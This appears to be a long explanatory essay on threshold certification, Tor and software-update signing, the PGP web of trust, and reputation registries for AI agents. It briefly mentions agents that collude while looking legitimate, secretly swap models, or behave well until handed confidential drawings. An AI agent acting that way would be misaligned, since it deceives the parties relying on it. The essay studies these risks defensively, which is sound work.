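Suppose up to f of the n certifiers are dishonest and may sign false attestations or refuse to sign true ones. The threshold k must be greater than f, or the dishonest certifiers could issue a false certificate by themselves. It must also be no greater than n − f, because only n − f signers may remain if the dishonest certifiers all refuse. Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, so n must be at least 2f + 1.

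Tolerating one dishonest certifier therefore requires at least three certifiers and a threshold of two. Tolerating two requires five certifiers and a threshold of three. Four certifiers are too few if two are dishonest, because the threshold k would have to be both at least three and at most two.

The minimum of 2f + 1 certifiers assumes that honest certifiers never make mistakes. In the earlier example, each certifier wrongly accepts 10% of bad agents. If a supplier bribes one of three certifiers under a 2-of-3 rule, its bad agent is accepted whenever either of the two honest certifiers errs, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. That is almost twice the rate for one honest certifier alone. Under a 3-of-5 rule with one bribed certifier, at least two of the four honest ones would have to err, and the probability falls to about 5%. A relying party that worries about one bribe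 should therefore want more than three certifiers.

More certifiers don't help if the threshold stays put. Suppose three certifiers would lie for $10,000, $50,000 and $200,000. A false certificate costs $10,000 under 1-of-3, $60,000 under 2-of-3 and $260,000 under 3-of-3. If a fourth certifier joins who would lie for $5,000, and the threshold stays at two, the price drops from $60,000 to $15,000. (An honest but lenient newcomer does similar damage if suppliers can choose whom to ask.)

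### Agreeing on one list

Certifiers may also need to keep a shared record, such as a list of revoked agents. This is harder because a dishonest certifier can tell different things to different people.

Suppose A, B and C maintain the list under a 2-of-3 rule, C is dishonest, and the network between A and B is slow. C proposes to A a version 8 of the list that revokes the supplier's agent, and A and C sign it. C then proposes to B a version 8 with no changes, and B and C sign that. Both lists are now valid, and the supplier's agent will show the manufacturer the one that doesn't revoke it.

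A and B could prevent this by waiting to hear from each other, but on an unreliable network, nobody can tell a slow certifier from one that will never answer. If the group always waits for more than n − f certifiers, f silent ones can block it forever, so k can be at most n − f, as before.

To rule out two conflicting versions, any two groups of k signers must have at least one honest member in common, who would refuse to sign both. Two groups of k drawn from n certifiers share at least 2k − n members. Up to f of these may be dishonest, so 2k − n must be at least f + 1. Setting k as high as possible, at n − f, gives:

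2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

Tolerating one dishonest certifier takes four certifiers, three of whom must sign. Any two groups of three out of the four share at least two members, and at least one of those two is honest. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that tolerating f dishonest participants takes 3f + 1 participants, of whom 2f + 1 must sign.

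A certificate for a single agent doesn't need the larger number of certifiers, because it doesn't have to agree with any other record. Three certifiers, one of them dishonest, could issue attestations safely, but they would need a fourth to run the revocation list safely.

### Software updates

The Update Framework is a design for protecting software updates. Updates attract attackers because one stolen signing key could let an attacker install a malicious program on every customer's computer. The framework uses separate signatures and divides the signing among several roles. For example, one role approves the software, and another, called root, approves the keys that every role uses.

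In Nmap's *TUF client spec*, an early specification of the software that checks updates, the root file lists the keys for each role and how many of them must sign. A project might require three of five root keys and two of three release keys. The client accepts a file as validly signed only if enough of the right role's keys have signed it. If a thief steals one release key, the root holders can sign a new root file that leaves that key out. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* explains that every permission in a project traces back to the root keys. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, uses similar roles so that one compromised key need not compromise the whole system.

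The Update Framework must support thresholds for all roles except minimally trusted ones designed to use one key, but a project can still set a threshold of one. The framework also doesn't check who holds the keys it counts. Five keys on one engineer's laptop satisfy a 3-of-5 rule, and a thief who takes the laptop gets all five. Even if five people hold the keys, those people may all work for the same company and approve whatever its build system produces. The scheme protects well against theft but much less against a company that deliberately ships bad software.

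### Tor's nine authorities

The Tor network hides who is talking to whom by passing traffic through a chain of relays, which are computers run by volunteers. A user's software chooses these relays from a list. If an attacker could supply a list containing only the attacker's own relays, Tor would not protect anyone who used that list.

A few servers called directory authorities publish Tor's list of relays. In an early design, the software believed whichever signed list was most recent, so any one authority could mislead it. The Tor Project's *Tor directory protocol, version 3* rightly concludes that adding authorities under this 1-of-n rule would have made the system less secure. In the present design, each authority sends the others a signed vote on which relays are running and what they are like. The authorities then compute the result and sign it, as the Tor Project describes. The list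 is valid only if more than half of them have signed, according to the slides for *Attacking and Improving the Tor Directory Protocol*. There are now nine authorities, so a valid list needs at least five signatures.

In January 2010, the Tor Project found that intruders had broken into two of the seven authorities in use at the time, fewer than the four needed to forge a list (Tor Project, 2010). The long-term keys were stored elsewhere, but the signing keys they had approved would remain valid until April and May, so the project replaced the keys and told everyone to upgrade. According to the Tor Project, the intruders apparently never realised what they had reached, so this was a mild test of the threshold. Under the old rule, though, either server alone would have been enough to mislead users.

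A worse case had come in May 2008, without a break-in. Debian, a version of Linux, had shipped a faulty copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Keys made with it were so predictable that an attacker could find them by trying the possibilities. Dingledine (2008), in *Tor security advisory*, reported that at least three of the six authorities' keys were weak, which was "uncomfortably close" to the four an attacker needed. One supplier's bug had exposed keys that an attacker would otherwise have had to steal separately. Dingledine (2008), in *Tor 0.2.0.26-rc is out*, reported that the other authorities had generated their keys with unaffected software, so Tor was saved because its authorities didn't all run the same system. In 2014 another OpenSSL bug, Heartbleed, exposed the memory of servers that used it, and the Tor Project blocked the signing keys of the affected authorities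 as a precaution.

Tor's majority rule also falls short of what a shared list requires on an unreliable network. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor*, observe that the protocol depends heavily on messages arriving on time, which leaves it vulnerable to ordinary network trouble and deliberate floods of traffic. A second weakness follows from the arithmetic above. Two groups of five out of nine may share only one member, so one dishonest authority could help two conflicting lists reach a majority by telling each half of the group something different. Preventing this with up to two dishonest authorities would require a threshold of six.

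### Thousands of witnesses

Syta and colleagues doubted that nine servers were enough against a determined government, and proposed that thousands of Tor's relays sign the list too. In their design, called witness cosigning, an authority sends each statement to a large group of witnesses before publishing it. Each witness checks what it can, keeps a public copy and adds its signature. The user's software then accepts the statement only if, say, half of the witnesses have signed it.

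Collecting thousands of separate signatures would be slow and bulky, so the witnesses form a tree. Each witness combines its own response with those from the witnesses below it and passes the result up, until the authority has one short signature for the whole group. The signature also records which witnesses were missing, which the relying party can't learn from a FROST signature. For 8,192 witnesses, the combined signature takes up at most about 1.1 kilobytes, whereas separate signatures would take up about half a megabyte.

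Syta and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 33,825 witnesses. With 8,192, a round of signing took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, and a scheme based on secret sharing beyond about 32. The witnesses were programs running on at most 32 machines, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds on each round trip. The experiment therefore shows that the system can sign quickly with thousands of witnesses, but not that thousands of independent organisations would agree to take part. The group also could not be open to everyone, because one party could pose as many witnesses and have its opinion counted many times, which is known as a Sybil attack.

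Witnesses can notice that a date is wrong or that an authority has rewritten its own history, but they usually can't tell whether a certificate is true. If two certificates give different keys for the same website, the witnesses may not know which is genuine, but they can make sure that the public sees both. An attacker who steals the authority's key must therefore either steal many witnesses' keys as well or reveal the forgery to honest witnesses. Certificate Transparency has a similar aim, but a thief can defeat it with the keys of one certificate authority and two logs.

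### Two designs for agents

Project NANDA, whose contributors include researchers at MIT and several technology companies, has designed a directory for AI agents. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes a short index entry for each agent that points to a longer signed record, called AgentFacts, of the agent's skills, address and any audits. A relying party can set its own policy for these records, such as accepting only certain issuers or requiring at least two independent audits. The manufacturer could use the two-audit requirement directly as a 2-of-n rule.

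The two-audit rule is only a proposal, and Raskar and colleagues report no experiment with it. They also don't say what makes two audits independent, which is the hard part. Their sample record for a Salesforce translation agent lists one auditor, "Capabilities Auditor v2.1", and the issuer of the agent's certification is Salesforce itself. A relying party that required two independent audits would have to reject this agent.

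Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, went further and tested a design, but it has no threshold. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which certifies only that organisation's agents, and one signature is enough. A thief who steals the supplier's signing key can impersonate the supplier's agents but nobody else's. The web's certificate authorities have no such limit by default, so the design improves on them without requiring a second signer.

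The tests covered 14 kinds of attack on simulated organisations, with agents built on five different models. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without ATI to 84% with its blocking checks on, although some of those results were filled in by reasoning instead of measurement. For the 11 attacks measured throughout, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as without ATI. The checks worked best where there was something exact to compare. For example, ATI caught every secret replacement of an agent's model, none of which were caught without it. Collusion between agents that both had permission to act was stopped in about a third of trials with or without ATI, because it looked like legitimate work.

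ATI would do little to protect the manufacturer with the confidential drawings. The supplier's own authority records which model, tools and instructions the supplier has approved, and ATI checks that the agent is running them. If the approved instructions tell the agent to keep customers' drawings, the agent still passes the check. ATI also relies on the supplier's computer to report accurately what it is running. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware that can attest to what a computer runs, and independent witnesses for the activity logs, but they built neither. Requiring attestations from several brands of hardware would not fully solve the problem, because chips from different makers can share a physical weakness that defeats all their attestations at once.

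### Several signatures on one report

Suppose three certifiers each have an independent 1% chance that their key will be stolen in a given year. The chance that at least two keys are stolen is about 0.03%, so a 2-of-3 rule cuts the risk of a forged certificate more than thirtyfold compared with relying on one certifier.

But if all three certifiers honestly sign based on one laboratory's report, and the laboratory wrongly passes 10% of bad agents, those agents get certified whatever the threshold. The purchasing agent can't detect this, because the signatures are just as valid as if each certifier had run its own tests.

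A second reader helps if the first is careless or corrupt, because it can catch a certifier that signs despite a "fail" in the report. But it can't find a mistake that leaves no trace in the report, such as a test that used only dull drawings.

A threshold might even make this worse. A certifier that knows two others must also sign has less reason to pay for its own tests, especially if the others' reports are free. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing to avoid approving arbitrary messages, but they leave the choice of checks to each application, and FROST combines signatures whether or not the signers were careful.

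Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses to a software update could make a real second check by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the result with the version they are about to sign. They would then no longer depend on the developer's computer, though they would all still miss a flaw in the source code itself. An AI agent's behaviour has no single correct output to compare against, so each certifier would need its own tests and its own access to the agent.

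Syta and colleagues also suggest collecting two signatures from each witness, one to confirm that it has seen a statement and another to confirm that it has checked it. Attestations for agents could make a similar distinction, with each certifier stating which tests it ran itself and whose evidence it used. The purchasing agent would then count two attestations that cite the same report as one. A certifier could still copy a report and claim to have run the tests, and its signature would be valid.

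## PGP's web of trust: every user vouches and every user decides whom to believe

Browsers and threshold schemes both depend on somebody to choose the certifiers. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an e-mail encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, has no official certifiers. Any user can certify any other, and each user decides whose certifications to trust. In *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, Zimmermann (1994) promised users secure communication with people they had never met, "with no secure channels needed for prior exchange of keys".

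To send Frank a secret message, Alice encrypts it with his public key, and only his secret key can decrypt it. But anyone can create a key labeled "Frank", and if Alice uses an impostor's key, the impostor can read the message. People who know Frank therefore sign his key to confirm that it is his. Users often sign keys at key-signing parties, where they check each other's identity documents, and then upload the signed keys to public key servers. Alice searches these servers for a chain of signatures from her key to Frank's.

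### Whose key it is, and whose word to take

PGP users have to distinguish believing that a key belongs to the person it names, which makes the key *valid*, from believing that this person checks carefully before signing anyone else's key. People tend to call both beliefs trust. Alice might be certain that a key is her brother's and also know that he would sign anything to be polite. She should then treat his key as valid but disregard its signatures on other keys.

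The Linux Foundation's *PGP web of trust delegated trust and keyservers* explains that the software calculates each key's validity, but the user has to set the trust for each key. These trust settings stay on the user's own computer, while signatures are public.

GnuPG is a free program that follows OpenPGP, the standard based on PGP. By default, it treats a key as valid if Alice has signed it herself, or if one person she trusts fully or three people she trusts marginally have signed it. The signers' own keys must be valid too, and the chain back to Alice can have at most five steps. PGP itself required only two marginal signers, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*.

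Here is the GnuPG rule at work in a small network:

| Key | Who signed it | Alice's trust in the owner | Valid for Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alice | Full | Yes, she signed it herself |
| Carol | Bob | Marginal | Yes, one fully trusted signer |
| Dan | Bob | Marginal | Yes, one fully trusted signer |
| Erin | Bob | Marginal | Yes, one fully trusted signer |
| Frank | Carol, Dan and Erin | None set | Yes, three marginally trusted signers |
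| Grace | Frank | None set | No |

Alice can write to Frank, whose key is three steps from hers. She can't rely on Grace's key, because she has never said that she trusts Frank to check other people's keys. If Erin had not signed Frank's key, Alice couldn't rely on his key either, because it would have only two marginal signatures.

The rule is 1-of-n for the signers Alice trusts fully and 3-of-n for those she trusts marginally. Full trust is risky because stealing one fully trusted signer's key is enough to make Alice accept false keys, as with browsers' certificate authorities.

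### Three signatures, one opinion

Frank's key appears to have three supporters, but Alice knows their keys only through Bob. Suppose a thief had stolen Bob's key before Alice collected the others. The thief could create keys labelled Carol, Dan and Erin, sign them with Bob's key, and use them to sign a false key for Frank. Alice thinks reasonably well of the real Carol, Dan and Erin, so she would give these keys marginal trust, and GnuPG would accept the false key for Frank.

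Stealing Bob's key is enough, so if each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, the risk is at least 1%. It would be one in a million if an attacker needed three independent thefts. *Method for authenticating a channel in large-scale distributed systems*, a patent on a remedy for this problem, warns that several paths with the same point of failure give "a false sense of security".

As a remedy, *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems* (Reiter and Stubblebine, 1997) proposes counting only paths that share no intermediate key. Alice's three chains to Frank all go through Bob, so they count as one. If Alice has also signed the key of an old friend, Heidi, and Heidi has signed Frank's, the count rises to two, because the chain through Heidi shares no intermediate key with the chain through Bob and Carol.

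A theorem that Karl Menger proved in 1927 gives this count a precise meaning. For any two points in a network that have no direct link, the largest number of paths between them that share no intermediate point equals the smallest number of points whose removal would cut every path. Alice and Frank have at most two such paths between them, and removing Bob and Heidi leaves none.

The number of keys to remove is also the number an attacker has to corrupt. Suppose the attacker wants Alice to accept a false key for Frank, and honest users sign only genuine keys. Every chain from Alice to the false key must then include a signer whom the attacker has bribed or fooled, or whose key the attacker has stolen. Two separate chains require two such signers. An attacker who has corrupted only Bob can invent a thousand people and have them all sign the false key, but all thousand chains still go through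 Bob and count as one.

Menger's theorem also implies that if Alice can find only two separate paths to Frank's key, the holders of two keys could have faked everything she sees. She should therefore trust Frank's key no more than two paths warrant, however many signatures it carries. She also has to be careful about what she signs, because an attacker who tricks her into signing two false keys gains two separate paths.

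Every extra link is another chance for error, so Reiter and Stubblebine also limit the length of the paths. With a limit, the two sides of Menger's equation can differ, because cutting all the short paths may take more keys than there are separate short paths. Counting separate paths is then the cautious choice because it never overstates how many keys an attacker needs. It is also easy to check, since Alice can look through the list of paths and see that no key appears twice. Checking the other number might take a computer impractically long.

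Finding the largest set of separate short paths is also hard. When paths may have four or more intermediate keys, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Reiter and Stubblebine therefore used approximations that can miss a path but never report more separate paths than exist. They tested these on random parts of a collection of 7,529 linked keys from 1995. When the better approximations fell short of the true number, it was usually by one path.

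Reiter and Stubblebine put this into a web service called PathServer. A user entered two keys and a maximum path length and got back a picture of the separate paths between them. Users didn't have to trust PathServer, because they could fetch the signatures and check that the paths were real. It handled more than 2,000 searches in its first four months or so.

PathServer could not detect one kind of dependence between paths. Reiter and Stubblebine point out that software has access only to keys, so it can't tell when the people behind two keys act together, as two close friends might. They left it to the user to strike out such paths.

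### The network people built

The web of trust started out sparse. According to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*, only about a third of keys in January 1996 had a signature from any other key, and only a sixth had two or more.

In *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011) examined a copy of the key servers' database from December 2009. It held about 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 were still valid and had signed another key or received a signature. In the largest *strongly connected set* of these keys, a chain of signatures led from every key to every other. This set contained about 45,000 keys, less than 2% of the total, and only their owners could make much use of the web of trust.

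Even inside this set, the average distance between two keys was about six steps, one more than GnuPG allows. Three quarters of the keys could reach at most about 30,500 others within five steps. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that every user trusts every signer along the way, and nobody can see the real trust settings.

The most discouraging result for anyone who hoped to spread the risk is that most keys in the set had signatures from only one or two others in it. A key with so few signatures can't satisfy the three-marginal rule or have more than two separate paths leading to it. Most users therefore had to trust somebody fully, so in practice the web was largely a collection of 1-of-n rules.

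Ulrich and colleagues found that the set was robust to the loss of keys, as happens when they expire. They had to remove 14,000 keys at random, or about 5,000 of the best-connected ones, to halve its size. But an attacker who steals a key leaves it in place and uses it to sign false keys, and a network with so few separate paths offers little protection against that.

Some users had meanwhile gone back to central certifiers. Three organisations, among them the German publisher Heise, had signed about 4,200 keys in the strongly connected set. Ulrich and colleagues recommend a signature from one of them as a good way for newcomers to join. The set barely shrank when the researchers removed all three, so the certifiers made joining easier but were not needed to keep the set connected.

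The design also required a lot of its users. Alice has to judge how carefully each signer checks identities, and she can do that only for people she knows. Wolf and Ortega-Arjona (2024), in *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network*, report that two GnuPG developers argued that relying on a stranger's signatures is generally unreasonable, and that the web therefore works no further than friends of friends. Leiding and Dähn (2016) noticed that the usual measures of trust paths did not account for whether the e-mail addresses along them still worked.

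Many people also mistook the key servers for a kind of telephone book with verified entries, according to Neal (2019), who helped build a replacement. In fact, nobody had checked the entries. *Fake PGP Keys For Crypto Developers Found*, by IamTheRealMike, reported that fake keys turned up in 2014 in the names of Erinn Clark, a Tor developer, and Gavin Andresen, the maintainer of Bitcoin. Users were supposed to check software downloads with the developers' genuine keys. One person who tried to verify Clark's genuine key found 30 signatures on it but no path of trust to any of the signers.

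### The flood of 2019

In the last week of June 2019, somebody attached tens of thousands of worthless signatures to the keys of two well-known OpenPGP contributors, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor counted about 55,000 on one key, which had grown to 17 megabytes. Neal counted nearly 150,000 on Hansen's.

Wolf and Ortega-Arjona note that an attacker can create 10,000 throwaway keys in a few minutes and use each to sign the victim's key. At roughly 500 bytes per signature, this adds 5 megabytes to a key that is normally a few kilobytes. The key servers accepted signatures from anyone, copied them to each other and handed them out with the key. They could not delete anything, because their designers wanted to stop governments from removing keys.

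The false signatures didn't mislead anyone about whose keys these were. Alice has set no trust for the invented signers, so GnuPG gives their signatures no weight. But GnuPG still had to read them all, so checking one signed piece of software against Gillmor's key took 145 seconds of computing time instead of less than one. Users who couldn't refresh a flooded key also couldn't learn whether its owner had revoked it.

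GnuPG itself caused some of the damage. Neal's rival program, Sequoia, imported Hansen's flooded key in about five seconds. Neal also points out that the community had known of the weakness for years and that somebody had published an attack in 2013. In *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, Hansen (2019) was very worried about users without technical knowledge, but not about Linux kernel developers, who were skilled and close-knit.

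In July, GnuPG released a version that ignores all signatures by other people when it fetches a key from a server. Its lead developer, Werner Koch, conceded that this made the servers unusable for building a web of trust, in a note reproduced in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*. GnuPG still applies the old rule to signatures that users obtain in other ways, but most people had no other way to obtain them.

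The replacement server, keys.openpgp.org, e-mails each address to check that the applicant controls it and lists one key per address. By default it leaves out other people's signatures. Neal admits that looking up keys on such a server centralises trust, and would have preferred to avoid it. By then, messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal were accepting the first key they received for a contact and letting users who wanted to compare keys do so later.

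Wolf and Ortega-Arjona want to keep the old network but have servers pass on a signature only after the key's owner has approved it. In their experiment, this stopped the flooding, and users didn't need new software.

### Debian's thousand developers

Debian, a volunteer project, depends on the web of trust for its daily work. Its developers sign the software they upload, and Debian's servers accept an upload only if the signer's key is in the project's keyring. Wolf's talk *Learning from our keyring* counted 816 developers with the right to upload and 236 maintainers with narrower rights.

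Debian cared early on about how well its members' keys were linked. Its *Are you strongly connected?* (2003) measured the largest strongly connected set of keys just before a big key-signing at the annual conference. The aim was to get as close as possible to having a path between every two keys. Debian's keys are far more densely linked than those in the global web. In a later copy of the keyring with 909 keys, Wolf and Ortega-Arjona found one key with 683 signatures.

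But in Debian, a small team decides which keys to add to the keyring and which to remove, using signatures from existing members as its evidence. *Strengthening a Curated Web of Trust in a Geographically Distributed Project* (Wolf Iszaevich and Gallegos-García, 2016) therefore calls the scheme "curated".

The team had to use that power when computers became fast enough to threaten old, short keys. In *State of the debian keyring*, Martens (2014) quotes a colleague as saying that 61.5% of the keys were still short in February 2014. The team set a deadline, which nobody could do for the global web, and removed 287 keys whose owners had not replaced them. Eighteen months later, 195 developers' accounts still had a removed key. Some of those developers had probably stopped contributing anyway, but others may have been honest members who couldn't easily meet anyone to sign a new key.

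Debian's members meet, work on the same product and would notice if a colleague's key began to sign strange things. That fits the opinion of one user, Teemu Likonen, that the web of trust generally works only in tight communities (quoted in Ryabitsev, 2019, *New keyserver at keys.openpgp.org*). GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* likewise tells beginners to start with one or two other people.

### Agents that vouch for agents

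The manufacturer's purchasing agent would be a much better PGP user than Alice, because many of the complaints about PGP were about tedium, and tedium isn't a problem for software. The agent could check every signature on every key, look for revocations before each deal, and count separate paths to the supplier's agent. It could also lower its trust in a signer as soon as one of that signer's recommendations went wrong.

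Flooding would also be manageable if the purchasing agent fetched only signatures from signers it already knew. Owner approval is less suitable for agents than for PGP. It works for PGP because signatures on keys are all favourable, but a supplier whose approval was required for every statement about its agent would block the complaints.

A bigger problem is that one party can easily run several agents. Suppose the manufacturer trusts two firms, and each correctly certifies the key of an agent it has dealt with. Both agents then vouch for the supplier's agent. This creates two separate paths, and an attacker would need to control two keys to produce them. But if the supplier secretly runs both of the agents that vouched for it, getting the second key took almost no effort. This is a Sybil attack, and neither firm signed anything false. The attack is harder for a person at a key-signing party,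 who would have to pass as someone else face to face and show a second passport.

PGP signatures also aren't evidence of how a key's owner behaves. Debian's keyring can show which developer uploaded a package, but not whether the package is any good. The faulty copy of OpenSSL that weakened Tor's keys in 2008 reached users through Debian's normal process. Similarly, a perfect set of paths could convince the manufacturer that it is dealing with the supplier's agent, but not that the agent deletes confidential drawings. The supplier could also replace the model behind the agent the next day and keep the same key and its signatures.

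Signers could vouch for an agent's conduct instead, but that takes much more work. PGP users checked passports as a favour, which took a minute, but nobody is likely to run thousands of adversarial prompts for free. Since the relying party chooses whom to believe, signers have no reason to be lenient for the sake of fees, but without fees they have little reason to test anything. They would probably report on their own past dealings with the agent, and an agent that behaves well until it receives valuable drawings would get good reports.

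A version on Debian's scale looks more promising. Perhaps forty manufacturers that already know each other could vouch for suppliers they have bought from, with a small team to remove keys and handle complaints. Each purchasing agent would count separate owners instead of separate keys. The network of signatures doesn't show which keys share an owner, so the team would have to investigate that and vouch for what it found. This would make the team a certifier, able to fail in all the ways a certifier can.

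## Agent registries on Ethereum: certifiers weighted by reputation

The forty manufacturers could work out who owned each key because they already knew each other. On an open market, a purchasing agent mostly meets strangers, and the parties that vouch for them are usually strangers too. One approach is to record how often each party's vouching has been right and give more weight to those with good records.

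ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum, is a large attempt to collect such records for AI agents. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy and that users can add to but not erase. It also runs small programs, called smart contracts, that anyone can use for a fee. The standard's first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), dates from August 2025 and defines three registries.

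The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The Reputation Registry collects feedback from clients, who have dealt with the agent or claim to have. The Validation Registry holds attestations from certifiers, called validators. A validator inspects a piece of the agent's work and scores it, while a client only reports how a deal went, so a relying party shouldn't combine their scores.

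In the first draft of ERC-8004, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, so it could shut out clients it expected to complain. Under the current rules, any account can rate any agent except one that it owns or operates (Singh, 2026, *What is ERC-8004?*). Opening an account is free, so anybody can open one and leave feedback.

### One request, from owner to score

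Suppose the supplier's agent has produced a quote, and its owner wants to show that a validator has checked the work. The text of the standard on Ethereum's site sets out the steps:

1. The owner puts everything the validator needs, including the job's inputs and outputs, into a file and computes the file's fingerprint.
2. The owner sends the registry the validator's address, the agent's number, a link to the file and the fingerprint. The registry publishes this request.
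3. The validator fetches the file, checks it against the fingerprint and inspects the work. It might run the job again, or check evidence from secure hardware about which program ran.
4. The validator sends back a score from 0 to 100, with a link to its evidence if it wishes. The registry accepts a score only from the validator that the request named.
5. The manufacturer's purchasing agent looks up the score, or asks for the average score from a list of validators it trusts.

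The standard doesn't settle which validators deserve trust, whether they must put down a deposit, or what they lose if they lie. De Rossi and colleagues also allow a validator to be a k-of-n committee behind a single address, in which case the registry shows one score for the whole group.

The agent's owner chooses the validator, which invites certifier shopping. The registry publishes failed and unanswered requests too, but an owner can ask several validators privately and file a request only with one that has already agreed to pass the agent. ERC-8126, a related proposal on Ethereum's site, makes this even easier. Its verification providers give the detailed results, including a risk score, only to the holder of the agent's wallet, and posting an attestation to the Validation Registry is optional.

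### How much weight each certifier deserves

Suppose a certifier gives the right verdict with probability p, whether the agent is good or bad. If p is 0.9, the certifier approves 90% of good agents and 10% of bad ones. Its approval is therefore nine times as likely for a good agent as for a bad one, and multiplies the odds that the agent is good by p/(1 − p) = 9. If several certifiers err independently, the purchasing agent can multiply their factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best weight for each vote is log(p/(1 − p)). With natural logarithms:

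| Accuracy | Factor p/(1 − p) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

If the strongest certifier approves an agent and the other two refuse it, the total is 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.94. This is above zero, so the purchasing agent should accept, assuming that half of all agents are good and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The chance that the agent is good is about 72%.

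A simple majority of these three would reach the right verdict 83.4% of the time, which is worse than the strongest certifier's 90%. Weighting their votes raises this to 90%, but only because the other two can never outvote the strongest. A relying party that thinks it has three certifiers then depends on just one, and anyone who wants to buy a verdict needs to bribe only that one. Overruling the certifier with an accuracy of 0.9 would take three certifiers with an accuracy of 0.7, or six with 0.6.

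Accuracy can also be misleading. If 95% of agents are good, a certifier that approves every agent without checking is right 95% of the time. The formula would give it a weight of 2.94, more than the careful certifier with an accuracy of 0.9.

To avoid this, a relying party has to weigh approvals and refusals separately. The weight of an approval is the logarithm of a ratio: the share of good agents the certifier approves divided by the share of bad agents it approves. The certifiers in the earlier examples approve 95% of good agents and 10% of bad ones, so their approval has a weight of log(0.95/0.10) = 2.25. An approval from the certifier that approves every agent has a weight of log(1/1) = 0. But calculating these weights requires knowing how many bad agents each certifier has approved, and someone first has to discover that they were bad. The weights also assume that certifiers make errors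 independently, so two certifiers that share a fault would together get too much weight.

Scores based on only a few reports also need some caution. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a system for rating the tools and services that agents use, which relies on a "time-decayed Beta model". In the simplest Beta model, every rated item starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A single good report then gives a score of 2/3 instead of 100%, and 98 good reports give 99%. The decay makes old reports count for less, which suits agents because their owners can replace the underlying model overnight. Chard tested Cairn's scoring in simulations with liars, colluding raters and raters that camouflage themselves.

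### EigenTrust

A purchasing agent often has no record of its own for a certifier, but it can ask other certifiers and weight their answers by their reputations. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) shows how to do this for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were spreading fake files. The method gives each participant a single score that everyone uses.

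Each participant divides its trust among the others according to how well its dealings with them have gone. In each round, it passes its current score to them in those proportions. A fixed fraction of all the trust, say 20%, goes back each round to participants that the system's designers trusted from the start. After enough rounds, the scores stop changing.

Suppose the designers trust only certifier A. A divides its trust equally between B and C, B trusts only C, and C trusts only A. The final scores must satisfy:

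- A = 0.2 + 0.8 × C
- B = 0.8 × ½ × A
- C = 0.8 × ½ × A + 0.8 × B

The solution is 47% for A, 19% for B and 34% for C. C ranks above B because both A and B vouch for C.

Suppose an attacker mounts a Sybil attack with 1,000 invented certifiers that all praise each other. A, B and C give them no trust, so they end up with none. If the designers had instead given all 1,003 participants an equal share of trust at the start, the invented certifiers would have kept 99.7% of it.

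The trusted start helps less once the attacker has fooled somebody. Suppose a newcomer, X, tricks C into giving it half of C's trust. X rates nobody, so the system sends X's trust back to A, and X ends up with 12%. X then creates a single fake identity, Y, and the two rate only each other. Trust that reaches them now circulates between them, and only the 20% leaves each round. Together they hold 40%, while A, the only certifier the designers trusted, drops to 28%.

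Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust worked very well against three kinds of group attack but poorly against another, in which two kinds of malicious participants work together. For example, some might behave well to earn trust and then pass it to others that cheat.

### Cheng and Friedman's result

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric way of calculating reputations can withstand Sybil attacks, apart from useless ones such as giving everybody the same score. A symmetric calculation depends only on the pattern of who rated whom, and treats no participant as special.

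In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network by creating a fake participant for every real one and a fake rating for every real rating. If an honest certifier has the best reputation in the real half, its double has the same position in the fake half. A calculation that uses only the pattern of ratings must give both the same score, so the attacker gets a top reputation without earning it.

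Somebody therefore has to choose a starting point. Cheng and Friedman showed that reputation can resist Sybils if it flows outwards from a particular participant under suitable rules. Maximum flow is one such calculation, which treats ratings as pipes of limited width. Suppose the manufacturer trusts A up to 10 units, and A trusts X up to 3. X's score is 3, because A's pipe to X can carry no more, and X can't widen it by inventing partners. EigenTrust also has a starting point but lacks this protection, because it counts trust again each time the trust goes round a circle of participants.

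Even with maximum flow, a relying party that adds up votes can give Sybils too much influence. X can pass its 3 units on to any of its Sybils, so each of 1,000 Sybils can also have a score of 3 when the manufacturer looks it up. If the purchasing agent added up their votes, X would have 3,000 units of influence. The agent has to limit the combined weight of all votes that arrive through X to 3 units, much as a careful PGP user would count all the paths through one key as one.

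### What clients did with the registry

The Identity and Reputation Registries have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, and according to Singh they run on more than twenty networks in total. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three of these networks up to 13 May 2026: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC), and Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum. They counted 173,473 registered agents, most of which were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

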